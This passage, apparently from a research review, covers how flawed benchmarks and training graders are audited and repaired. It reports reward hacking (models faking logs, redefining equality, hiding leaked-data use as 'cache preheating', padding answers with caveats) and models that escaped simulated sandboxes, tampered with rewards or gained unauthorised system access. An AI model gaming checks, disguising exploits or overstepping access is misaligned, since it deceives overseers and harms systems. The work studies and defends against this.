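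OpenAI had a commercial interest in whether SWE-bench Pro stayed in use. When Artificial Analysis replaced it with DeepSWE, Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which scored 73. This is a reason for caution, since OpenAI designed, ran and reported the audit itself. But the people who then repaired the benchmark, some of whom work for its developer, Scale AI, found many of the same kinds of fault. The finding that SWE-bench Pro had serious problems is therefore well supported, although the 30% figure depends on OpenAI's filter and its definition of "broken".

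### Comparing the tests with maintainers' judgement

OpenAI's reviewers examined whether the tests matched the written task. Tests that match the task perfectly may still pass code that nobody would want to use. In March 2026, METR compared the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts.

Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without being told who or what had written them. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and this time approved only 68% of them. To adjust for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

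After this adjustment, the models' average score was still about 24 percentage points lower than under the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The result was similar when METR counted every change that maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, a standard that about 85% of the human-written changes met.

Some of the rejected changes were false passes in the narrow sense, because they failed to solve the reported problem or broke other code. Others were rejected only because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The benchmark's instructions don't mention those conventions, so an auditor who compares the instructions with the tests would find no contradiction.

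Maintainers' decisions are also an imperfect measure of the goal. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the previously accepted changes, could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human-written changes. The models had only one attempt and could not respond to comments. METR does not rule out that better prompting could close the gap, and the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

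METR found few false rejections. The 31 failed changes covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected acceptable work on only one of these (3.7%). This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI counted tasks whose tests *could* reject a correct solution, in a sample that models found difficult, while METR counted tasks whose tests *did* reject one. An unfair test makes no difference if the submitted code is wrong anyway. With only 27 tasks, METR's result is also compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%.

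### Anthropic's review of its training environments

A flawed training environment changes the model itself, unlike a flawed benchmark, which misleads the people who read its scores. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) described how the company tried to remove flaws from its training environments. Anthropic wrote it after several Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests.

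Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack rewards. From then on, it built tools to monitor what its models learn in reinforcement learning. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of all training environments before and during training runs.

In February, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Mythos Preview. The model addressed notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently learned to do this in environments that did mention one. The model also exploited a reward intended to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

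The honesty reward is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal failure. Honest answers often contain caveats, but adding caveats does not make an answer more honest. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version of the model saved before it learned these habits, and changed the environments. This supports repeating audits during training, because the model's behaviour revealed the fault while its effects were still fairly easy to undo.

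By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than its systems could check them. A person had to decide what to do about each flagged environment, and new faults were appearing faster than staff could remove or repair them. Anthropic also found that several configuration errors had caused some training runs to reward or penalise the model's private reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

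In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments in its main training runs for about a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while the people responsible for each environment tested and fixed it. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before Anthropic could use it in another training run.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors, and put them back only after fixing them. This rate is lower than in most of the independent surveys of published benchmarks and environments, but Anthropic does not give the number of environments or break the rate down by type of fault. Anthropic had already run an automated review of the environments, so the problems it flagged during the freeze probably include both faults that the review missed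 and known faults that staff had not yet dealt with.

Under the new process, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer than necessary. Other flaws went undetected. Anthropic says it is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

These errors complicate the case for keeping a person in the audit, which the CriticGPT experiments supported. Workload may partly explain them, since Anthropic's reviewers had trouble keeping up. Requiring reviewers to support each dismissal with evidence, such as a failed attempt to reproduce the exploit, would make such errors harder to commit but would slow each decision.

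Anthropic suspects that its investment in checking environments prevented more serious incidents. It can't establish this from its own history, because it has no comparable model trained at the same time without the checks. It also changed the software, the review process and many environments at once, so even if there were a clear improvement, it couldn't tell which change was responsible.

### Training a model on 80 flawed environments

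To find out what might happen without these protections, Anthropic trained a model from the Opus class, one of its larger model families, on 80 of its own flawed environments. Monitors had caught a model hacking the reward in some of these environments during a real training run, and quality reviewers had found others to be hackable.

The resulting model strongly pursued high scores and would take potentially harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic tested it in simulations where another language model supplied the results of its actions, so those actions could not affect real systems. The model tried to escape its simulated workspace, attacked simulated computer systems and would tamper with its own reward. Anthropic ran the same security simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

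The experiment is evidence that flawed graders can do more damage than inflating a score. Even if leaky tests barely affect performance on new problems, as in the experiment Rajan cites, a model may learn from them to cheat when it can. A developer who measured only its coding ability would miss that change.

The damage a typical missed flaw would do is much less certain. All 80 environments were flawed, whereas a normal training run mixes flawed environments with many sound ones. Anthropic had also found the flaws in all 80, so they may differ from the flaws that escape its monitors. Undetected flaws might be rarer or harder for a model to exploit, or they might teach subtler habits that monitors also miss.

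Comparing the model before and after training shows that the training changed its behaviour, but can't by itself show that the flaws in the environments caused the change. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained for just as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments. The public models are a weaker comparison than the model before training, because they also received training intended to improve their behaviour, which Anthropic reports can itself substantially reduce reward hacking.

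In August, Anthropic hypothesised that flawed environments had contributed to the real security incidents. Its later assessment gives this only limited support. Anthropic examined one concerning tendency, to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task, and found no single root cause for it in training. The tendency appeared in some reinforcement learning transcripts but did not become more common as training progressed, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. Anthropic's audits before release had also given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

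The same assessment describes an omission in Anthropic's first search for incidents. In July, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents, but the search had left out some tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. METR has since agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred.

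## Experiments that repair graders before they are used

When Anthropic repaired its training environments, it changed its software, its review process and many graders at once, so it couldn't tell which change helped. Controlled experiments can separate these effects. Researchers attack and solve the same tasks before and after a repair, then rerun the repair process with one part left out. Zeng and colleagues did this with their search-and-repair loop.

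### How the loop works

Zeng and colleagues divide a task into four parts: the written instruction, the workspace where a model attempts the task, the grader, and a list of files that pass from the workspace to the grader. The loop can change everything except the instruction.

The loop first isolates the grader. It runs the task's reference solution in a throwaway copy of the workspace and records which files change. The grader then moves to a clean workspace that receives only those files. This first version of the list is broad and usually includes the whole working directory, so it can still let through files that interfere with grading. Next, a model attempts the isolated task with the reference solution as a hint, and the loop drops the task if the model can't pass.

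Next, the hacker model looks for an exploit. It can read the grader and the file list but can't edit them. It has three attempts per round, and a judging model decides whether an attempt that earned credit was a hack or a legitimate solution. If it was a hack, the fixer model uses it and examples of good solutions to propose a patch to the grader, the workspace or the file list.

The patch has to pass three checks:

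- A reviewing model blocks it if it weakens a check, hides the tests or changes what counts as completing the task.
- The loop replays every good solution it has collected, and all of them must pass.
- A new solver, which sees only the original instruction, must pass the patched task.

If the patch fails, the fixer gets the reasons and tries again. If it passes, the hacker attacks the patched version. The loop stops after 15 rounds, or earlier if the hacker runs out of successful attacks.

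In one SETA task, a model had to repair a program that shuts down its worker processes in an orderly way. The original grader read log entries, which the hacker faked. The fixer changed the grader to monitor the processes directly and accept only one submitted file. Over the next three rounds, the hacker found three ways to substitute workers that behaved better, and the fixer then removed the program's permission to alter the original workers. After that, the hacker failed three times and the loop stopped. Claude Opus 5, which could see the grader's source code, had beaten both the original grader and the isolated one in all three attempts, but it failed all three times against the repaired grader. When it solved the task honestly, it succeeded in all three attempts at every stage.

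A different task shows why replaying old solutions isn't enough. A model had to write a command-line program that classifies images, and the fixer shortened the file list to block an exploit. All 11 known solutions still passed, but the new solver had organised its program differently and needed a file the fixer had removed. The loop rejected the patch, and the fixer put the file back on the list while keeping the new checks.

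### Weaker models protecting graders against stronger ones

For Terminal-Bench, Zeng and colleagues ran the loop with GPT-5.6 Luna, then had three stronger models attack the repaired graders. Each attacker made three attempts at each of 102 tasks. An attack counted only if it earned full credit and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, confirmed it was a hack. The table shows the share of attempts that counted for the original tasks, the tasks after isolation alone, and the fully repaired tasks.

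| Model | Attack success, source hidden | Attack success, source visible | Legitimate solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 30.1% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 96.1% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 94.4% → 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 19.9% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 89.9% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 91.2% → 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 19.9% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 78.4% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 81.4% → 79.1% |

A weaker model can therefore make graders much harder for stronger models to cheat, at least while the source stays hidden. When Opus 5 could read the source, it still cheated successfully in most attempts.

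A model in training normally can't see the grader, so the hidden-source figures are more realistic for current models. The other figures are relevant to later models, which may work out what today's attackers have to read. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the loop and gives an example from KernelBench, a set of tasks that involve writing faster code for graphics processors (GPUs). Twice, hackers that could read the source found a way to make the reference program look slow. A stronger model without the source never found it in 49 attempts, although it could have worked it out from how the task defines a speed-up.

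The attacks that still work are concentrated in a few tasks. With the source hidden, Opus 5 beat 18 of the 102 repaired tasks, and on those it succeeded in about two attempts out of three. A developer with access to the stronger model could find most of these tasks by running three attempts on each repaired task, then drop them. But three attempts can miss rarer exploits, and a developer preparing for a model that doesn't exist yet can't run the test.

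The legitimate solve rates changed little. Opus 5's rate fell from 93.1% to 91.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but with 306 attempts at each stage, the data are also compatible with a true drop of about six percentage points.

Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment on 53 KernelBench tasks with a different weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Opus 5's attack success rate fell from 93.1% to zero with the source hidden, and from 98.1% to 81.1% with it visible. Most of the hidden-source drop came from isolation, which cut the rate to 3.1% before any patches. The legitimate solve rate fell from 98.7% to 98.1%. On one task, the loop accepted five repairs and stopped because its own hacker had stopped looking for exploits. Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved the real computation to hardware that the grader's timer did not measure.

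The results were weaker on 155 SETA tasks, which are closer to what developers use for training because software generates them in bulk. Opus 5's attack success fell from 90.1% to 35.1% with the source hidden and from 98.9% to 74.2% with it visible. Opus 5's legitimate solve rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3%, and Gemini's fell from 92.5% to 84.5%, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

Model fees for the repairs averaged about $1.45 per task for Terminal-Bench, $1.65 for SETA and $4.42 for KernelBench. These estimates leave out some calls, including those for patch review.

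### Which parts of the loop matter

Zeng and colleagues also ran the loop with parts removed and compared the loop with a single repair. The table shows how Opus 5 performed against the graders each approach produced, on the same 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Version | Attack success, source hidden | Attack success, source visible | Legitimate solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original graders | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
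| Full loop | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| No isolation | 33.3% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Hacker can't read the source | 25.8% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| File list can't change | 24.2% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| One repair, with validation | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One repair, no validation | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| No replay of known solutions | 9.5% | 65.7% | 87.6% |
| No fresh solve | 9.8% | 73.2% | 91.5% |
| No patch review | 13.7% | 66.3% | 93.5% |
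| No validation | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

Isolation matters most against attacks that are already public. In a separate test, Zeng and colleagues gave the attackers descriptions of eight documented exploits, all of which interfere with the software that runs the grader. With these descriptions but no source code, Opus 5 succeeded in 95.4% of attempts on the original tasks, 18.3% after isolation alone and 5.2% after the full loop. Without isolation, the loop reduced the rate only to 82.0%. The earlier loop by Zhong and colleagues, which did not begin by isolating the grader, reduced the success rate of hinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks only from 50% to 39%.

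On the isolated tasks, Opus 5 did worse with the hints (18.3%) than without them (30.1%), presumably because the hints pointed it to exploits that no longer worked. A developer who tests a repaired grader only against published exploits will therefore overestimate its security.

Isolation does little against an attacker who can read the source, and Sol even succeeded more often with isolation than without it. Most of the improvement against these attackers comes from the patches, which are much better when the loop's own hacker can read the source too. Without that access, the weaker hacker finds too few of the flaws that a stronger attacker who can read the source will use.

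To test whether repeated search is worthwhile, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated task and had the fixer address them all in one repair. They compare the full loop's attack success rate of 63.1% with 72.5% for the single repair, but the 72.5% comes from the version without validation, which also rejected many more ordinary solutions. With validation, the single repair left attack success at 83.3%, so repeated search looks more valuable than their comparison suggests. Part of the advantage may come from the loop's higher spending, since the single repair cost about $0.24 per task.

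On one programming task, repeated search fixed a weakness that a single repair had left in place. The single repair gave the grader its own tests, but those tests depended on a helper function that submitted code could alter. The full loop made the same kind of repair, then attacked it, found the weakness and removed the dependency. Opus 5 beat the grader from the single repair in all three attempts and the grader from the full loop in none.

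Later rounds reduced attack success less than earlier ones. With the source visible, it fell from 96.1% after isolation to 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. With the source hidden, it hardly changed after the fifth round.

### Repairs that reject good work

The version without validation had the lowest attack success rate in the table, 57.5% with the source visible, but its legitimate solve rate was only 71.2%. The extra protection is small enough to be chance, but the loss of 20 percentage points in legitimate solves is too large for that. The repaired graders had become a worse measure of the task. Subtracting the attack success rate from the legitimate solve rate gives a rough estimate of how well a grader separates honest work from cheating. The difference is 28 points for the full loop and 14 without validation.

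Most of the damage came from tasks whose graders stopped accepting any of Opus 5's honest solutions. Opus 5 failed all three ordinary attempts on 27 of the 102 tasks, compared with 2 after the full loop. Because a grader that rejects everything also rejects attacks, those tasks probably account for some of the apparent protection.

No single check explains the difference. Removing the replay of known solutions lowered the legitimate solve rate to 87.6%, while removing the fresh solve or the patch review had no clear effect on it. The checks may catch some of the same problems. Patch review also guards against patches that make the task easier or turn it into a different one, which solve rates can't detect.

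Zhong and colleagues accidentally produced a more extreme case on KernelBench. To save computation, they accepted a patch whenever the reference solution still passed, without having a new solver attempt the task. The fixer blocked the standard way of submitting custom GPU code along with the exploits. The check missed this because the reference solution never uses that method, even though the task's instructions demonstrate it. Attack success fell to 0% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, but their legitimate solve rates also fell to 0%, from 98% and 90%.

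The fixer caught the mistake once, in the eleventh round, when it tested its patch with a solution of the blocked kind. The solution failed, so the fixer relaxed the restriction, and Gemini's legitimate solve rate rose to 94%. Two rounds later the rate was back at zero, because the loop had copied the stricter patch from a pool of repairs shared between tasks. The pool lets other tasks reuse a good fix, but it spreads an overly strict one just as easily. The final grader for the task that Zhong and colleagues tested contained repairs from 13 other tasks.

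Zhong and colleagues then had the fixer relax the restrictions that blocked honest solutions, which restored the legitimate solve rates to 98% and 92% with attack success still at 0%. When they applied the same correction to the fifth round's grader, 61% of Gemini's unhinted attacks succeeded. Before the correction, that grader had stopped all of those attacks, but largely because it rejected everything, including all of Gemini's honest solutions. The grader did not remain secure without the excess strictness until the eighth round. The uncorrected graders from both rounds stopped all of Gemini's unhinted attacks, so the attack success rate alone would not have revealed this difference.

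Using a model as the solver did not remove the problem in the earlier loop. On the 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, attack success without hints fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, but the legitimate solve rate also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, a model had to debug a program for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The fixer added a check that compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. This stopped hackers from faking success, but it also rejected solvers that had changed the formula the program minimises.

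The repaired graders may have been right to reject some of these lost solves. Neither team had anyone judge the ordinary attempts, so an honest but wrong solution that the old grader accepted also counts as a legitimate solve. A repair that correctly rejects it lowers the rate.

### Repairs aimed at honest mistakes

A hacker model searches for ways to cheat, but many false passes come from incomplete or careless work. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified to catch such wrong fixes.

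In the first stage of their method, a model writes additional tests for each problem and rewrites any that depend on incidental details of the reference fix, such as the wording of an error message. The method then adds tests for lines of code that the fix affects but no test executes. In the second stage, a model writes variants of the reference fix, some of which contain subtle errors, and three models vote on whether each variant behaves the same as the original. The method adds a test to reject any wrong variant that passes, and loosens any test that rejects an equivalent variant. The hacker in Zeng and colleagues' loop, by contrast, looks only for wrong solutions that pass.

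Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the 500 tasks. Thirty leading systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the old tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

Yu and colleagues call the rejected patches incorrect, which is right only if the new tests are fair. In their main example, the task is to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The new test uses a password that isn't stored as text, and it rejected 25 patches that didn't convert the password to text. A user with such a password would reasonably call this a bug, but the request, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention such passwords. In its own audit, OpenAI counted tests for unstated requirements as faults. The loosening step gives limited protection against unfair tests,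 because it acts only when at least two of the three voting models recognise a rejected variant as equivalent to the reference fix.

*CodeHacker* (2026) uses a similar two-sided search for programming competitions. Before testing any contestant's program, a model attacks the tool that checks whether test inputs obey the problem's rules. The model looks for illegal inputs that the tool accepts and unusual but valid ones that it rejects, then refines the tool.

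### When a patch can't fix the design

BenchJack uses a simpler repair loop, in which it attacks a benchmark, a coding agent patches the benchmark, and BenchJack attacks again. Wang and colleagues first tried a single round of patches on all ten benchmarks in their survey. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones for every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks still hackable after one round | Main remaining weakness |
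|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 6% | Loose matching of short answers |
| OSWorld (desktop computing) | 8% | Credit for calling a task impossible without giving a reason |
| AgentBench | 15% | Some checks still run in the model's workspace |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23% | Submitted files can still influence the test output |
| NetArena | 69% | The model's code runs inside the grader's own process |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80% | Submitted code can still influence the test output |
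| SkillsBench (coding skills) | 90% | Workspace shared with the grader |
| Terminal-Bench | 95% | Workspace shared with the grader |
| MLE-bench | 99% | Answers recoverable from public data |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | Workspace shared with the grader |

Wang and colleagues continued for up to three rounds on the first four benchmarks in the table. The share of hackable tasks started near 100% on most of them and fell below 10% on all four, reaching zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

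They left out the other six because those benchmarks had what they call fatal design flaws. A model with full control of the workspace where the grader runs can alter the software that any new check relies on, and so get around each patch. Wang and colleagues call such flaws "design choices to be undone". The best predictor of whether patches held was whether the grader's evidence comes from a process, user account or workspace the model doesn't control. MLE-bench shows that this separation isn't sufficient. It keeps its private answers out of the model's reach, but a model with internet access could reconstruct them from public data.

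The "under 10%" result therefore applies to benchmarks that had already responded well to one round of patches, and should not be expected elsewhere. But a design flaw prevents repair only if the repair process can't change the design. Terminal-Bench was one of the six, and its patches lacked grader isolation, which Zeng and colleagues automated. Opus 5 with the source visible could still cheat on most of their repaired Terminal-Bench tasks, so isolating the grader makes patching worthwhile but leaves the repair incomplete.

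Isolation can't help when the finished work doesn't show whether the model did the task. Zhong and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task that requires the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. From inside the workspace, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so a grader would need access to the underlying storage to tell them apart.

Wang and colleagues report how many tasks remain hackable but not how many honest solutions the patched benchmarks accept, and some of their patches look too strict. One gives zero to every attempt, honest or not, at OSWorld tasks whose expected answer comes from the machine the model controls. Another requires MLE-bench submissions to score above the gold-medal threshold, where matching it used to be enough. Wang and colleagues count this patch as a success because it stopped the exploit on one task, but a perfect submission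 on that task only equals the threshold, so no honest model can win gold either.

### What the loop takes for granted

Zeng and colleagues keep the instructions fixed, so their loop can't repair a task whose instructions contradict its tests or omit a requirement. OpenAI and others found many such faults in published benchmarks. A fixer may loosen a test that is too strict, and the reviewing model can allow the change, but no step in the loop checks for overly strict tests.

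The loop also needs a reference solution to draw up the file list and check patches. Programming benchmarks usually have one, but open-ended research tasks may not, and any solution that does exist may be only one of many good approaches. The replayed solutions and the fresh solve add some variety, but a patch can pass both and still exclude an approach that nobody tried.

The choice of tasks also limits the results, because Luna could both solve and hack all 102 of the Terminal-Bench tasks used. Luna might find nothing to repair on a task that only a stronger model can hack. If Luna can't solve a task, the fresh solve would reject every patch, including good ones. Developers want graders for tasks that current models can't do, because the next model can learn most from them, but the experiments don't show how to validate repairs to those graders.

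Finally, a model decides what counts as a hack, both in the loop and in the evaluation. If the judge in the loop mistakes a hack for an honest solution, the fixer never receives it, and repeated mistakes of this kind can end the loop early. The same mistake in the evaluation makes the repaired grader look safer than it is. Sol judged every attack in the final tests, including its own. If the judge in the loop misses the same kinds of hacks as Sol, an exploit could survive every round of repair and never be counted in the reported success rate.

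## Experiments that repair rewards used in training

A developer who repairs a grader before training has to guess what the trained model will try. Because every update changes the model, training can lead to exploits that the original model would almost never have produced.

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on 256 programming tasks with flawed graders. With no defence in place, the model hardly cheated for about 50 training steps, but its hacking rate passed 20% by step 72 and averaged 66% over the last ten of 160 steps. The team then tried repairing the graders during training.

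### How online repair works

At each step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Whenever an attempt passes, a set of detectors examines what its code did. They ignore the model's explanation of the code. They check whether the attempt

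- changed the tests or the files that control them;
- read data files or settings that could contain the answers;
- interfered with the comparison of results, for example by redefining equality so that any answer counts as correct;
- gives different results when rerun in a clean workspace without those files.

If a detector raises an alarm, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, gets up to three tries at patching the task. It can move the grader to a separate process, lock the tests, hide exposed answers or add test cases. The patch takes effect only if the instructions and existing tests remain intact, the exploit now fails, and the reference solution still passes, along with earlier attempts that passed without an alarm.

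The system can also copy a structural patch to similar tasks, as long as their instructions stay intact and their known good solutions still pass. In the main experiment, the repair model wrote only 11 patches, and the system made 341 copies to cover all 256 tasks. The repairs took about half a GPU-hour, compared with at least 108 GPU-hours for a full training run.

The attempt that revealed the flaw keeps its reward, because a penalty would encourage exploits that avoid the detector. When Lu and colleagues penalised attempts that a judging model flagged after reading the reasoning, the model being trained learned to describe its use of leaked test data as "cache preheating". Under online repair, the model's explanation affects neither the reward nor the decision to patch, so the model gains nothing by disguising an exploit. It can still gain from exploits that the detectors miss, since nobody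 patches them.

After a patch, the exploit loses its advantage without any special penalty. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, and of 16 attempts, 12 use an exploit, two solve the task honestly and two fail. Before the patch, exploits and honest solutions both have an advantage of about +0.38. If the model made the same attempts after the patch, the honest solutions would have +2.65 and the exploits −0.38. This works only if at least one attempt solves the task honestly. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task at that step.

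### Repair compared with penalties and removal

Lu and colleagues trained a separate model under each defence and tested it on 120 tasks that were not used in its training, leaving the flaws in those tasks in place. They judged whether solutions were correct using a separate check that was hidden from the training process. Pass@8 is the share of tasks for which at least one of eight attempts is correct. The hacking rate is the share of attempts that passed the visible tests but failed the separate check, averaged over all 160 steps. It therefore includes honest mistakes that the visible tests missed.

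| Defence | Hacking rate during training | Held-out Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Remove flagged tasks | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Give flagged attempts no reward | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Leave flagged attempts out of training (masking) | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair before training, no copying | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Repair before training, with copying | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training, no copying | 0.30% | 44.2% |
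| Repair during training, with copying | 0.06% | 46.7% |

The model's Pass@8 was already 24.2% before this training, so online repair added about 22 percentage points. The model learned almost nothing useful in the undefended run, which ended at 21.7%.

Penalties, masking and removal used the same detectors as online repair, so differences in their results come from how each method responds to an alarm. Removing tasks did worst. By step 55, only 5 of the 256 tasks remained. One false alarm is enough to remove a task, and the detectors wrongly flagged about 1.5% of valid solutions in the online repair runs. At that rate, a group of 16 valid solutions would have a 22% chance of triggering removal.

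Penalties prevented hacking, but they penalized more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks, often because slow programs ran out of time in the clean workspace. Masking avoids penalizing valid solutions, but on hard tasks it often left no difference in reward to learn from. Preventing hacks matters most on hard tasks, because exploits appeared 2.4 times faster there than on easy ones.

The advantage of repair over penalties and masking is less certain than its advantage over no defence. The model trained with online repair solved 56 of 120 tasks, compared with 48 for masking and 46 for penalties. Lu and colleagues report that repair's leads over masking (p = 0.043) and penalties (p = 0.015) are statistically significant, but their calculation accounts only for the choice of test tasks. They trained each model once, with the same random seed, so luck in training could also have contributed.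 When they delayed the patches by 20 or 50 steps, hacking stayed below 0.4% in both runs, but the models solved 54 and 47 tasks, respectively. If much of that seven-task gap is luck, repair's eight-task lead over masking could be too.

The table is also good evidence for copying patches, but weaker evidence that repairs have to happen during training. Repair before training failed without copying because the search fixed only nine tasks. With copying, six patches and their copies protected 192 tasks, and the hacking rate was as low as with online repair. Exploits still worked on the other 64 tasks, but they never earned enough reward to spread. The search before training was also weaker than the loop by Zeng and colleagues, since it worked from what the untrained model could already exploit.

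### Do false alarms cancel out?

Lu and colleagues prove that a false alarm can't damage a grader if every patched grader that keeps the instructions intact treats all valid solutions alike. When the detectors flag a valid solution, the system accepts a patch only if it makes that solution fail while the reference solution still passes. Under this assumption no patch can do both, so the system leaves the grader unchanged.

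The assumption is false for some graders. In the image-classification task from the previous section, a patch accepted every known solution but rejected a new valid one. If a detector had wrongly flagged the new solution, the patch would have blocked it while still accepting the known ones.

The theory held up well in the experiment. The detectors raised 448 false alarms on 29,709 valid solutions, and the checks rejected every patch that followed. If the alarms were independent, the true failure rate could still be up to about 0.7%. The tasks favoured this result because they specify which functions to write and what each should return, so valid solutions have less room to differ.

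The proof also covers only patches that follow a false alarm. A patch that correctly blocks an exploit may still shut out an unusual valid solution. Zeng and colleagues' loop has a new solver attempt the patched task, but this system relies on stored attempts to represent other approaches. If those attempts include a hack that the detectors missed, the system would reject a good patch for blocking that hack.

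### Weak tests and habits that remain

The first set of detectors looks mainly for tampering and leaked answers. Lu and colleagues built another 32 tasks with isolated, locked graders that had only two or three test cases each. One task gives a number a and asks for the largest value of gcd(a XOR b, a AND b) over all positive integers b less than a. The tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The model learned to return 1 for every number of the form 2ᵏ − 1, but the correct answer for 15 is 5.

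To catch such shortcuts, another detector generates five new inputs from the instructions and runs all the passing attempts on them. If two attempts give different outputs, at least one is wrong. The repair model then writes new tests, with expected answers from the reference solution. This cut the hacking rate over 60 steps from 22.3% to 2.1%, whereas the original detectors left it at 22.2%. Held-out Pass@8 was 35.0% with or without the extra detector, so fewer false passes did not measurably improve skill in this short run.

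Repairing graders after a model has learned to cheat is much less effective. Lu and colleagues started online repair on a model that hacked in 88.3% of its attempts. Hacking on the training tasks fell to zero within two steps, but after 80 steps the model still hacked in 85.7% of attempts on held-out tasks with flawed graders. A developer who looked only at the repaired tasks would have thought the problem was solved. This result supports Anthropic's decision to return to an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

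The experiment differs in several ways from the training of a leading model. Qwen3-4B has 4 billion parameters, and Lu and colleagues first trained it on 8,000 honest examples and 3,000 examples of hacking, so it could already cheat in several ways. The repair model was eight times larger than Qwen3-4B, but a developer training its best model has no larger model to make the repairs. All the tasks were single-turn Python problems, and the same team designed both the flaws and the detectors. The model trained with repairs didn't exploit two kinds of loophole missing from its training, but neither did the models trained with penalties or masking.

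### Learning a correction from preferences

A patch to a test suite can target one exploit. Many rewards are formulas instead, such as a score for average traffic speed, and the error may lie in how the formula weighs one outcome against another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the written formula and learn a correction g, so that

repaired reward = written reward + g.

Each round begins by training a policy on the current reward. Someone then compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an older controller or one that imitates a few human examples. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, because the comparison only needs to reveal what the trained policy does wrong. Finally, the method fits g to all the comparisons so far.

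The correction minimises

L_pref + λ₁ · mean over A of [g(x)² + g(y)²] + λ₂ · mean over D of [g(preferred)²].

Here x and y are the two behaviours in a pair. A contains the pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly, and D those it ranks wrongly. L_pref, the usual loss for learning from preferences, adds −ln σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)) for each pair, where R is the repaired reward summed over a behaviour and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The λ₁ term discourages changes where the written reward was right. The λ₂ term favours lowering the reward of the bad behaviour over raising that of the good one.

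For example, suppose the written reward gives 10 to self-driving cars that block a motorway's entry ramp and 6 to cars that let others join, but people prefer the second behaviour. Either lowering the 10 to 5 or raising the 6 to 11 would correct the ranking. The raise adds 25λ₂ to the loss, while the cut adds nothing to the λ₂ term. Favouring cuts suits the errors that Shang and colleagues identify as most harmful, where a reward scores bad behaviour too highly. Both weights shrink over successive rounds, so the comparisons can outweigh the preference for cuts if the written reward has a different kind of fault.

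Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulations: traffic control, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. Optimising the written rewards led to blocked ramps, needlessly strict lockdowns and cheap but harmful insulin treatment. In the grid world, standing at the sprinkler made all the tomatoes look watered.

By the end of training, the repaired rewards produced policies at least as good as those from every competing method. After only two updates, their policies were much better in every environment except traffic control, where one competing method matched them. The competing methods included learning a reward from preferences alone and correcting the written reward with the standard loss. Correcting the written reward was also less stable with the standard loss, because the repaired reward gave too much credit to the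 reference policy's poor choices.

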